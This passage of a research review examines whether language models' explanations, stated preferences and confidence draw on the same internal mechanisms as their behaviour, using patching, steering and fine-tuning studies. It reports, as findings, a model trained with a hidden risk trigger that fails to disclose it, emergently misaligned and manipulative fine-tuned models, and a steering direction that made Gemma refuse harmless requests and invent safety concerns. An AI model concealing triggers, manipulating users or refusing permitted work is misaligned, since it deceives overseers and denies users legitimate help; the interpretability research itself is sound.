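A more direct test copies a state, called the donor, from the run that produced the answer into the run that produces the explanation. Inserting a state from another run can change the explanation regardless of what the state represents, so a change alone doesn't show that the explanation used the state's contents. The control is a second donor that differs from the first only in the variable of interest. In the cue experiment, this second donor came from a run where the expert had recommended a different wrong option.

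Eftekharizadeh measured how far the probabilities that Qwen3-1.7B gave to the possible first words of its explanation moved. On the scale used, 0 is no movement and 1 is the movement caused by changing the option named in the prompt. The donor with the original cue moved the probabilities by 0.194, about a fifth of the effect of changing the cue. The donor with the other cue moved them by 0.189, so the size of the shift depended very little on which cue the donor had.

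The two numbers can be split into a part common to both donors and a part that depends on which option the cue named:

generic part = (0.194 + 0.189) / 2 = 0.1915

cue-specific part = (0.189 − 0.194) / 2 = −0.0025

Nearly all of the movement would have happened whichever option the expert had recommended, so it can't be evidence that the explanation received information about the expert's choice.

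This happened because the patch matched states by their position in the text, but the two runs' words didn't line up, so it patched states from the cue's words onto words of the question. Eftekharizadeh fixed this by using a neutral sentence of the same length, in which the expert "did not conclude what the answer is". The generic part fell to −0.005 and the cue-specific part to −0.001, both indistinguishable from zero. Another donor, which mentioned an expert recommending a nonexistent option Z, produced a generic effect of −0.053, about ten times as large, but again almost no cue-specific effect. An odd prompt can apparently disturb an explanation without transferring anything about the cause of the answer.

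This test used only 40 questions and one model. The confidence interval for the cue-specific part ran from −0.020 to +0.011, so the result rules out a large effect but not one of about 2%.

### Decoding the cause and then changing it

Researchers can also check whether the activations contain information about the cause. They fit a direction in the residual stream that predicts the variable, then test it on new examples. Here the variable was the option the expert had named. The fitted model reconstructed the differences between cues with an R² of 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect.

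Information can be present in a model's activations without influencing its output. The cue's words are still in the prompt, so we would expect them to leave some trace in the activations. Decoding worked best at the second and third layers, close to the input, where the model has transformed the words least. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, shows the difference between presence and influence. The cue raised its choice of the wrong option by only 29.7 points, less than half the effect in Llama-3.2-3B, but decoding worked almost equally well in both (0.941 and 0.955).

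Eftekharizadeh tested for influence by editing the state at the token just before the model's answer. The explaining run can read this state through attention. One edit erased the state's component along the cue direction. The other replaced that component with the value it would have had if the expert had named another option. The table gives each edit's effect as a percentage of the effect of changing the cue in the prompt.

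| Model | Effect of erasing | Effect of replacing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.00% | −0.02% | No detectable effect |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.001% | +0.012% | Detectable when replacing, but negligible |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.28% | 0.00% | Clear effect when erasing, but a control reproduced most of it |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.06% | +0.047% | Passed when replacing, with unequal edits |

As with the copied states, the raw effect includes whatever any similar edit would do. The useful quantity is the excess over a control edit:

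specificity = Δ(edit along the cue direction) − Δ(same type of edit along a control direction)

Here Δ is the change in the explanation's first-word probabilities. The first control was a random direction that followed the typical pattern of activations at that point in the model. The second, the shuffled-label control, came from the same fitting procedure after randomly scrambling which option each cue had named. It shows how large an effect the procedure can produce without the correct labels.

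Llama-3.2-3B had the strongest effect, but it failed the second control. Erasing the cue direction clearly had more effect than erasing the random direction in all three repetitions of the test. Erasing the shuffled-label direction, the second control, reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the cue direction's effect, and passing required strong evidence that this share was below half. The two edits were similar in size, so a larger control edit can't explain the high share.

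The shuffled-label control may be somewhat too strict. Scrambling the labels doesn't change the activations, so the control direction still mixes real differences between cues and may contain some information about them. The cue direction also had a detectably larger effect than this control in two of the three repetitions. The failure shows that most of the effect didn't depend on having the right direction for the right pair of options, but some of it may have.

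*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) used similar controls to study a point in training when a small model performed worse than chance. Researchers decoded a direction that distinguished repeated from non-repeated mentions and suspected that it caused the errors. Removing shuffled, random or orthogonal directions had almost no effect, so the decoded direction passed the comparison that the cue direction failed. But removing it made performance worse instead of better, which contradicted the suspected explanation even though the effect was specific to the decoded variable.

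### The one model that passed

Llama-3.2-1B met the criterion when Eftekharizadeh replaced the cue information. The effect exceeded both controls in all three repetitions. It was only about 0.05% as large as the effect of changing the cue, but its small size alone isn't a reason to dismiss it.

The bigger problem is that the edits differed in size. The direction vectors all had the same length, but replacing a state's component along a direction changes the state only by as much as the two runs differ along it. The runs differed most along the cue direction, so the cue edit was about three times as large as the shuffled-label edit and twelve times as large as the random one. A larger edit would tend to have a larger effect regardless of its direction.

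Replacing the cue also changed both which option the expert recommended and whether the expert agreed with the answer being explained. The model always had to explain option X, which the expert recommended in the original cue but not in the replacement. The explaining run might have been sensitive to the disagreement rather than to which option the expert recommended. A cleaner experiment would make the edits equally large and vary the recommended option while keeping the level of agreement the same.

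### Why a failed test does not show separation

For the failed tests, Eftekharizadeh concludes that a shared mechanism is "not established". This is weaker than saying that the answer and the explanation use separate mechanisms.

Changing the cue in the prompt slightly changes how the explanation begins, so information about the cue must reach the run that generates the explanation. It could come from the state that produced the answer, or the model could read the expert's sentence again. The decoding test edited one direction at one position and left that sentence in place. If the model can get the same information from the sentence, erasing it elsewhere may have little effect, even if the explanation normally uses both sources. The information might also be spread over several positions or take a form that a single direction can't capture.

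A test can even miss a mechanism that researchers already know about. When Eftekharizadeh measured the cue's effect over a whole sequence of tokens instead of at one position, the ratio for the answer fell from 2.85 to 1.28, and a single random component reproduced 104% of the effect. The circuit behind the answer was still there, but the measurement had become too noisy to find it.

To argue that the mechanisms are separate, researchers would need a test that reliably detects shared mechanisms where they exist, and they would need to apply it to the pathways an explanation could plausibly use. It would also help to find an intervention that changes the answer but not the report, provided the same method could have changed the report. The cue experiment doesn't provide this evidence. It is also artificial, because the cause is written into the prompt. A bias learned in training might be harder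 to find, but the model couldn't reread it in the prompt.

### Limits of activation patching

The controls above assume that patching measures a component's effect accurately. Most experiments patch one component at a time, which can miss interactions between components. Suppose a model's explanation mentions price if the model gets information about price from either the prompt or a state left over from its choice. Patching either source alone would change nothing, so both would look irrelevant.

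Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculated how much patching one component at a time can miss in an idealised case. Each component's output is one number, later components respond linearly to earlier ones, and the final result is a cubic function of all the outputs. With two components, such a function has 10 coefficients, but single patches determine only 7 combinations of them, leaving 30% undetermined. With five components, they determine 16 of 56, leaving 71.4% undetermined. In real models, single patches didn't miss interactions completely, but they often gave much weaker evidence of them than patching two components together did.

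They propose a direct check. Let Y(u, v) be the model's output score when component A has the replacement value u and component B has the replacement value v, with 0 standing for a component's normal value. Then calculate

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0) − Y(0, v) + Y(0, 0)

If T is zero, B has the same effect whether or not A has changed. If T is large, measuring B alone will give wrong predictions once A changes. Calculating T takes two extra measurements for each pair of values.

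Kadu and colleagues applied it to a well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small that identifies the recipient of an action. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then has John handing over a drink, the circuit predicts "Mary" as the next word. In a typical run, changing an earlier attention head altered a later head's effect by only 2.62% of its usual size, although individual cases could differ much more. Single patches may therefore be a reasonable guide to how these heads' outputs combine. However, the experiment fixed the later head's output, so it didn't test whether the earlier head changes that output.

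Patching can also put a model into a state that it would never reach normally. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, cites a 2025 paper showing that some large patching effects come from activating circuits that the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs. A patch that changes an explanation could therefore create a connection between answer and explanation that doesn't normally exist. The library flags patched activations that are unusually far from those in normal runs.

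### When attribution patching gives the wrong ranking

Attribution patching introduces a further source of error because it only estimates what a real patch would do. It multiplies the change in a component's activation, δ, by the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes at the starting point. This works if the rate stays the same along the way. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that the main error is

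error ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

where H describes how the gradient itself changes as the activation changes. Most of this error comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, so looking only at the patched component doesn't reveal it.

In a comparison of attribution patching estimates with real patches across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error for the five components with the largest true effects was between about 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, one attention head that helps detect repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching. If the model used that head to produce a self-report, an analysis limited to the top 20 components by attribution patching would miss it.

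It's hard to say in general whether such errors make two tasks look more or less alike. If the later layers distort the estimates in the same way for both tasks, the attribution maps could agree partly because they contain the same errors. If the distortions differ, they could hide real overlap.

Zhang and Wang suggest screening all components with attribution patching, then correcting only the estimates that look unreliable. They identify these by comparing the error term above with the estimate. On one GPT-2 task, this achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting every estimate, with 28% of the computation. The correction can also increase the error. On one task with Pythia-410M, a single-step correction raised it from 22% to 47%, but splitting the correction into smaller steps fixed the problem. When a claim depends on only a few components, researchers can avoid the approximation by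 patching those components directly.

### Questions to ask about a claim of overlap

- Is the overlap larger than for a comparable prompt on the same subject that doesn't ask the model about itself?
- Does the result survive a change of attribution method, and a change from whole components to neurons or connections?
- Did direct patches confirm the components that matter most to the claim?
- When a copied state changed the explanation, did a similar state with different content change it differently?
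- When researchers edited a decoded variable, did the effect go in the predicted direction and exceed that of an equally large edit fitted to shuffled labels?
- If the test found nothing, could it have detected a shared mechanism, and which other paths did it leave open?

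## Learned preferences that shape both choices and reports

An accurate description of a preference that a model learned in training must come from something in its weights, because the preference isn't written in the prompt for the model to read. Researchers create such preferences by fine-tuning a model on choices that follow an unstated rule. Because they know the rule, they know what a correct report would be, and in open models they can look for the weights that the choices and the reports depend on.

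### Teaching a preference through choices alone

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make decisions on behalf of 100 characters. Each character made one kind of decision. Macbeth always chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed in the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos. The researchers gave each character a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute, and the character preferred the option with the higher weighted score. Macbeth was therefore as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The models saw 50 choices per character but not the weights.

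Each model then made 50 new choices per character. The researchers used logistic regression to estimate the weights that best predicted these choices. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighed each attribute, without stating a choice. These reports correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

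The models couldn't have inferred these weights from their earlier choices, which weren't in the conversation. General knowledge about condos also explains little of their reports' accuracy. When the original models answered the same questions without having seen the characters' choices, their reports correlated with the trained models' weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. This rules out reconstruction from visible text as the main explanation, which few of the behavioural tests of self-knowledge do.

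Plunkett and colleagues also trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. The training even helped with characters who had never appeared in the fine-tuning, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. For these characters, the models relied on their native preferences from before fine-tuning, and the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

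The result for native preferences is harder to interpret, because common sense about cereal could guide both the choice and the report. The models may also have learned to use the −100 to +100 scale better. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* found, for single neurons, that training on correct reports can teach a model to report a state without reading it.

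Even the first result doesn't identify a mechanism. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that learning to make the choices may have incidentally taught the models to report accurately, without introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* says the experiment has strong controls against guessing from the input, but notes that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge rather than monitoring of the decision process. Deciding between these explanations requires access to these models' weights, which OpenAI doesn't publish.

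### Accurate choices came before accurate reports

Atkinson and colleagues, one of whom is Plunkett, repeated the experiment on Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. They trained adapters on the choices alone, with no examples of reports. In their version, a character values an option x according to a linear utility function:

U(x) = Σ pᵢ · (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

The sum is over five attributes, where pᵢ is the character's weight on attribute i, xᵢ is the option's value on that attribute, and minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of its range. Dividing by the range puts miles, decibels and square feet on the same scale.

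As a simplified example, suppose Gregor Samsa cares only about price, with a weight of −100, and room size, with a weight of +40. Hotel A is a quarter of the way up both ranges, so it scores −25 + 10 = −15. Hotel B is halfway up the price range and three quarters of the way up the size range, so it scores −50 + 30 = −20, and he chooses A. If his weight on room size were +60, A would score −10 and B would score −5, and he would choose B. A model can learn the weights from enough choices like this, even if the weights are never stated.

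Atkinson and colleagues compare three sets of weights: the intended weights p, the weights p̂ that they infer from the model's choices, and the weights p̃ that the model reports. They calculate two correlations for each character and average them:

decision performance = corr(p̂, p)

report accuracy = corr(p̂, p̃)

Report accuracy compares the reports with what the model does, even if the model has learned the wrong preference.

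The researchers first trained five models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Before training, all but the smallest reported their preferences better than chance, probably because common sense guided both the choices and the reports. All five learned to make the new choices, and their decision performance reached about 0.9. But only the 32B model began to report the new preferences accurately.

They then tuned the training of the 32B model and saved copies, called checkpoints, along the way. The table compares two of them.

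| | Checkpoint 1000 | Checkpoint 3000 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision performance | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Report accuracy | 0.25 | 0.83 |

At checkpoint 1000, the model already had preferences that guided its choices well, but it could hardly describe them. Its choices improved only modestly between the checkpoints, so the much larger gain in report accuracy needs a further explanation. If reports simply drew on whatever drove the choices, they should already have been fairly accurate at checkpoint 1000.

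The early failure also depended on how the model had to answer. When Atkinson and colleagues let the same checkpoints write a chain of thought before reporting, report accuracy stayed comparatively high throughout training, though this was a single run. The model may have tried out choices in writing and inferred its preferences from them, but nobody has tested that explanation. The early failure seems to have been at least partly an inability to report without intermediate steps.

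Some of the smaller models, the 4B and 8B, ended up with negative report accuracy, meaning they tended to say they wanted more of an attribute when their choices favoured less of it. Atkinson and colleagues offer only a speculative explanation for this.

### Where the model stores the preference

To find out what had changed between the checkpoints, the researchers removed the adapter's contribution layer by layer, both from the first layer upwards and from the last layer downwards. They recorded the layer at which the correlation with the intended weights was halfway between its value with the full adapter and its value with no adapter. This layer was five or six layers earlier in checkpoint 3000 than in checkpoint 1000, for both choices and reports. The preferences had apparently moved to earlier layers.

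Storing a preference in an earlier layer could help the model report it, because a transformer computes its layers in order. The model may already have circuits for putting preferences into words before any fine-tuning. If the adapter adds a preference to the residual stream after the layers containing those circuits, the preference can still affect the choice of A or B but comes too late to affect the report. Adding it at an earlier layer would make it available for both.

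Comparing two checkpoints can't show that the move caused the improvement, because other things changed during the same training. Atkinson and colleagues therefore controlled which layers could learn the preference. They used the 14B model, which has 40 layers and doesn't report accurately when the adapter covers all of them. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became markedly more accurate. To check whether training fewer weights explained the gain, they also froze the early layers and trained only the later ones. Report accuracy was then about zero or negative.

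This is fairly good evidence that location matters, but it may not be the only factor, because a model confined to its early layers might also store the preference in a different form. The result also doesn't explain why the 32B model moved its preferences to earlier layers without being forced to.

The results carried over only partly to Google's Gemma-4. The researchers tried 15 training configurations on two model sizes, and only runs with the 31B model combined accurate choices with accurate reports. Report accuracy either rose together with choice accuracy or stayed low, with no delayed rise. But an adapter from a run with accurate reports stored its preferences early, as in Qwen.

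### Comparing the weights behind choices and reports

If choices and reports draw on the same stored preference, the same parts of the adapter should matter to both. Atkinson and colleagues tested this with 32 pairs of small adapters. They trained both adapters in a pair on the same choices by one new character, one on top of frozen checkpoint 1000 and the other on top of frozen checkpoint 3000. The frozen model could already do the task, so the adapter had little to learn except the character's preferences. The researchers kept pairs in which both adapters made accurate choices, but report accuracy was below 0.3 on the early checkpoint and above 0.9 on the late one.

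They used a more careful form of attribution patching to estimate how much each output of the adapter contributed to each task. They increased all of the adapter's outputs together from zero to full strength, calculated gradients at seven points along the way and averaged the results. For choices, they attributed the change in the model's probabilities for its reply of A or B. For reports, they did the same for the digits of the reported weights. This gave two long lists of scores, a for choices and b for reports. Attribution similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

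attribution similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The similarity is 1 if the scores have the same pattern, 0 if the patterns are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose an adapter had only three outputs, with scores of 3, 1 and 0 for choices. If the scores for reports were 3, 0 and 1, the similarity would be 0.9. If they were 0, 1 and 3, it would be 0.1.

The adapters with accurate reports had an average attribution similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 for the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.16 to 0.36. Shared wording is unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups received the same kinds of prompts. A smaller sample of ten pairs, chosen without the filters for accuracy, gave a difference of 0.21.

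The measurement depends on using more than one gradient step. With a single step, the difference was only 0.06 and its confidence interval included zero, so a single-step analysis could easily have missed it. The difference was about 0.3 with four steps and 0.26 with seven.

The groups also differed in which layers contributed most. In adapters with accurate reports, the total contributions to choices and to reports both peaked at layer 38. In the others, the contribution to reports still peaked at layer 38, but the contribution to choices peaked at layer 49. This fits the idea that adapters with inaccurate reports store the preference too late for reporting to use it, since anything added at layer 49 can't affect layer 38 in the same forward pass.

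Attribution scores are estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues followed them with a direct intervention, cross-task patching. They ranked the adapter's weight matrices by importance for one task, switched on only the top k, and ran the other task. They then measured how much of the full adapter's effect came back:

recovered share = 1 − D(full, top k) / D(full, none)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of output probabilities is from another. A share of 1 means the top k matrices reproduce the full adapter's output, and 0 means they do no better than the frozen model alone. Adapters with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices to recover a given share. In these adapters, the matrices that mattered to choosing were also good at producing the report, and those that mattered to the report were also good at producing the choice.

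Even randomly chosen matrices recovered more in these adapters. Atkinson and colleagues see this as a further sign of sharing, but it could also mean that the adapters on the later checkpoint differ more generally, for example in how easily a few matrices reproduce an adapter's effects.

That possibility matters because every accurate adapter used checkpoint 3000 and every inaccurate one used checkpoint 1000. The 32 pairs cover 32 characters but compare only two frozen models, so anything else that changed between the checkpoints could have affected attribution similarity. The researchers also looked within checkpoint 1000, where report accuracy varied widely between characters. Across 100 characters, attribution similarity correlated with report accuracy at 0.197, with a confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.375. This was in the expected direction but accounts for only about 4% of the variation,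 and Atkinson and colleagues describe it as a sign of life.

### Applying the measure to a single model

Someone deciding whether to trust one model needs to know how often attribution similarity would classify that model correctly, which depends on the spread within each group as well as the averages. The standard deviation was 0.26 for adapters with accurate reports and 0.10 for the others, so the groups overlap.

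This illustrative calculation assumes that the scores in each group are normally distributed with the reported average and spread. Suppose an auditor passes any model that scores above 0.25. For accurate reporters, this cut-off is (0.25 − 0.34) / 0.26 = −0.35 standard deviations from the average, so about 64% pass. For inaccurate reporters, it is (0.25 − 0.08) / 0.10 = 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so about 4% pass. If one model in ten reports accurately, 1,000 models would divide roughly as follows.

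| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate reporters | 64 | 36 | 100 |
| Inaccurate reporters | 40 | 860 | 900 |

About 61% of the models that pass are accurate, up from the original 10%, but more than a third of those that pass would still give inaccurate reports. If half of all models were accurate to begin with, about 93% of those that pass would be accurate.

A stricter cut-off of 0.4 would pass only about 41% of accurate reporters, but under the same assumptions they would make up about 98% of all passes, even if only one model in ten were accurate. This agrees with Atkinson and colleagues' view that high similarity is good evidence of accuracy, while low similarity is weak evidence against it. But the 98% figure depends on how often inaccurate reporters get such rare, high scores, and 32 adapters provide little evidence of that.

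Real models would probably be harder to sort, because the filters removed any pair whose reporter had middling accuracy, such as 0.6. An auditor would also need to set a cut-off for a new model and task, which requires examples whose accuracy is already known.

Some of the accurate adapters with low similarity may be correct confabulators. If so, attribution similarity would correctly separate them from adapters whose reports are grounded, and report accuracy would be the wrong standard for judging the measure. There is currently no independent way to tell such a case from an ordinary error of the measure.

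### A standing disposition in a narrow setting

These experiments cover a narrow range of preferences. The characters weigh five attributes and add up the results, so a full report needs only five numbers. Many human preferences don't combine this way. A traveller might care about noise only if the hotel is near the centre, for example, and it's unclear how well a model would report such a rule. Atkinson and colleagues also measured attribution similarity only in adapters on Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning all of a model's weights might spread a preference more widely through the model.

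The models also answered as fictional characters. The prompt asked how heavily "you" weighed each attribute, but the model may have learned "Gregor Samsa dislikes noise" like any other fact about him. It could then use that fact both to choose and to report. The report would be grounded in a shared representation, but this would be a less convincing case of a model knowing its own preferences. Asking what Gregor Samsa cares about, without mentioning the model's choices, might show whether the self-report uses anything beyond facts about the character.

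Because choices and reports took place in separate conversations, all they can share is a standing disposition, not the memory of a particular decision.

Cross-task patching also switches whole matrices on and off, so it doesn't show that the two tasks use the same information within those matrices. A more direct test would change the stored preference weight for one attribute, such as noise, and check whether choices and reports both shift on that attribute and no others.

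### Two effects of the same training

The main alternative is that training changes the behaviour and the description separately. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) raised this possibility about their own experiments in *Tell Me About Yourself*. They fine-tuned models to take risky or safe options in various scenarios, without labelling any option as risky. The models could then say which tendency they had. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, quote the earlier paper's caveat that the match might reflect "two different effects of the same training data" instead of a causal link between behaviour and report.

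This is an example of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses what it learned in fine-tuning to answer a different kind of question, without any examples in the prompt. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B on the risky and safe choices and found that an adapter on a single layer worked as well as one on every layer. What such adapters added to the model's activations nearly always lay along the same line across different tokens, including tokens from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The adapter was acting much like a steering vector, a fixed pattern that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

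Wang and colleagues also trained a steering vector directly, without an adapter, and it was enough to make the model identify its own tendency. They found that the words most promoted by an adapter's pattern for safe behaviour include "cautious", "lowering" and words for reduction in several languages. They propose that the model already had a representation of caution that many circuits use, and that fine-tuning only amplified it.

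If a single vector added to the activations changes both the choice and the report, removing it should remove both effects. This would count against the idea that the model stored "I am cautious" as a separate fact. But the report could still not depend on the disposition if the vector just makes the word "cautious" more likely. Asking the model how cautious a typical person is would help show whether the effect is specific to self-reports.

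In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extended the result to models trained to write insecure code and to manipulate a user into saying a particular word. An adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, on one layer was enough for the models to describe themselves correctly in 85% of replies about code and between 56% and 66% of replies about the target word. Steering vectors did about as well. But the vectors for risk and for insecure code pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and each did little to produce the other self-description. Fine-tuning probably strengthened a different concept in each case rather than creating a general ability to introspect.

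A single vector that the adapter adds everywhere can't explain the results with fictional characters, because it would push Macbeth and Thor in the same direction. But Wang and colleagues also studied a task that suggests how a model could treat them differently. They trained a model on distances and directions between known cities and an anonymous "City 12345", after which it could identify the city and answer questions about it. Adding a vector only at the tokens of the code name was enough to give the model this ability. An adapter could similarly add a vector at the name "Gregor Samsa" that contains his five weights, which the model could then use for both choices and reports. This would produce the kind of sharing that Atkinson and colleagues found, but nobody has yet shown that their adapters work this way.

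### When training changes behaviour but not the report

A model can easily learn a behaviour from fine-tuning and still fail to report it. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger. The model learned this almost perfectly, yet it was worse than the original model at reporting that it had such a trigger. Betley and colleagues had obtained better reports, so the failure may be specific to this model or training setup. Such failures matter for safety because a hidden trigger is the kind of behaviour people would most like a model to disclose.

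Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, found that retraining misaligned models changed their self-reports more than their behaviour. They first fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, which can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations. On a scale from 0 to 1, average harmfulness rose to 0.71 and the models' ratings of their own misalignment rose to 0.62. Training on the correct answers then reduced the self-ratings to 0.14, but harmfulness fell only to 0.43. Most of this gap came from the two smaller models, since the largest model's harmfulness fell to 0.18.

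If one state controlled both the behaviour and the report, we would not expect the second round of training to repair only the report. However, Vaugrante and colleagues scored each model by the most harmful of ten replies to a prompt. A model that had become mostly harmless but occasionally lapsed would still score badly, even if it described its usual behaviour accurately. Part of the gap between behaviour and report may therefore come from comparing a model's worst replies with its description of how it usually behaves.

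The simplest example of a report arising as a side effect of training comes from *Me, Myself, and π* (2026). Researchers trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with randomly assigned labels. They then asked the model what the first word of its answer was likely to be, restricting its reply to the 50 possible labels. The model could predict the label, although its training had never included this kind of question. The paper suggests that the model had learned to associate the label with questions about the prompt as well as with the prompt itself. Such a report can be accurate without drawing on anything worth calling a preference.

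### Preferences that researchers did not install

If fine-tuning can create a report as a side effect, it helps to study preferences that a model already has. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000. Using only these choices, they fitted a direction in the residual stream that predicts which tasks the model prefers. They then added this direction to one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's. As they varied the strength from the most negative setting to the most positive, the model's chance of choosing the first task rose from about 1% to 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

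The same direction also affected what the model said about itself. In one example, the model rated its willingness to do a task at 0 when researchers subtracted the direction and at 12 when they added it, on a scale of 1 to 10. This resembles the test for a shared representation, because the researchers found the direction from choices alone and it then shifted a report. However, this is only one qualitative example, and the intervention also changed much else. Subtracting the direction made the model refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns. Adding it made the model turn down work that it considered beneath it, which is hard to reconcile with a willingness of 12. The direction may have changed the model's whole manner, and the rating may have changed as a result. In Qwen-3.5-122B, a similar direction predicted choices, but adding it didn't control them in the same way.

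Risk-taking is a harder test for such preferences. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models' self-reported attitudes to risk mostly failed to predict their risky behaviour. Even questionnaires designed for the specific task predicted behaviour only weakly, and only within the same session. People show a similar gap. Their answers to different risk questionnaires agree fairly well, but their behaviour in one gambling task barely predicts their behaviour in another, so it is unclear whether the questionnaires and tasks measure the same disposition. Betley and colleagues got accurate reports of risk-taking partly because their training pushed the model towards one consistent tendency. A model without such training may have no single attitude to risk for its report to match.

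## How a model produces the confidence it reports

Confidence varies from one answer to the next, unlike a stored preference, so an accurate report of it needs information about the answer the model has just given. Researchers have traced stated confidence further through the network than any other report about a single run, partly because it is usually one number or phrase that they can compare with whether the answer was right.

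### When and how a model might compute confidence

Suppose a user asks what a hare's nest is called and the model answers "burrow" (the right answer is "form"). The user then asks how confident the model is. The model could work this out when asked, by looking back at the question and the answer. Or it could have evaluated the answer as soon as the answer was complete and stored the result, which it now only has to retrieve.

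Neuroscientists who study decisions distinguish two accounts of what confidence is based on. On a first-order account, the signal that selects an answer also determines the confidence in it. In a language model, that signal would be the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so a model that gave "burrow" a probability of 0.9 would report high confidence. On a second-order account, confidence comes from a partly independent evaluation of the finished answer. People sometimes fail to recall a name but recognise that the one they came up with is wrong. A model might similarly produce "burrow" and then rate it a poor fit for the question. A purely first-order system that always gives its most probable answer could report low confidence in it, but would have no basis for rating another answer higher.

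### Tracing the signal through Gemma 3 27B

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these accounts mainly on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. Gemma first answered trivia questions. It then received a new prompt containing a question, its own answer, a line break, and instructions to rate the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain" without reasoning. The prompt ended with "Confidence:", so the model produced its rating from the state at the colon. The other important position was the newline token directly after the answer. Attention can't reach later positions, so the state at the newline can't reflect the request for a rating, which comes after it.

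The researchers began with steering. They took the 25 answers that Gemma had rated highest and the 25 it had rated lowest, all correct, and calculated the average difference between the model's states in the two groups. Adding this difference at the newline raised Gemma's ratings and subtracting it lowered them, with the strongest effects at layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon worked best at layers 30 to 35, and steering one token after the newline had no effect.

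Steering might only have made confident words more likely, so the patching and noising experiments are stronger evidence. In the patching experiment, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other runs, which hid the answer and lowered ratings to the lowest class. Restoring the original newline state at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the state one token later recovered none. Restoring the final colon recovered nearly all of it, but only in the later layers, where the state is about to become the rating anyway. In the noising experiment, the researchers left the answer intact and replaced a single state with an average over confident and unconfident runs. This partly disrupted the ratings, most strongly at layer 25 for the newline and after layer 30 for the final colon.

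To test whether the newline state contained more than the content of the answer, the researchers swapped newline states between runs on different questions. A state from a low-confidence run lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence answer. These shifts were larger than those from swaps between runs with similar confidence, which also brought in content from a different question. The effect peaked at layer 26.

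Finally, they blocked attention between chosen positions in a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking attention from the colon to the newline changed about 21%. Together, the results suggest the following path.

| Step | Layers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
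| The newline reads the answer's tokens | 22–28 | Blocking this attention changes about 20% of ratings |
| The newline holds an evaluation of the answer | 21–26 | Steering, patching, noising and swaps all peak here |
| The final colon reads the newline | 30–36 | Blocking this attention changes about 21% of ratings |
| The final colon holds the confidence to be stated | 30 onwards | Steering peaks at layers 30–35, and patching restores the rating |

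Information about the answer can also reach the confidence rating without passing through the newline. With the longer prompt, cutting the link between the final colon and the newline had no effect, probably because the more than a hundred instruction tokens between them could pass the information on. Stopping every later position from reading the answer changed 70% of ratings, compared with 40% when only the newline could read it. Some positions after the request for a rating therefore probably read the answer directly, and any evaluation they carry out would be in response to that request. Kumaran and colleagues describe retrieval of a stored evaluation as the dominant path rather than the only one.

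They found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Gemma's answers to maths and multiple-choice questions. In Magistral Small, a 24B model that reasons in writing before it answers, patching and swaps again implicated the newline, but replacing the newline's state with an average no longer disrupted the ratings. Information about confidence had also built up over the written reasoning, so the model could presumably read it from the reasoning instead.

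### Why steering before the answer had no effect

The state at the colon just before the answer produces the probabilities for the answer's first token. If stated confidence were a readout of those probabilities, changing this state should change the rating. Steering, patching and noising it had no detectable effect on the rating. The researchers could decode a little information about the later rating from this position (an R² of about 0.2), but Gemma didn't seem to use it. A simple explanation is that there isn't yet an answer to evaluate at this colon.

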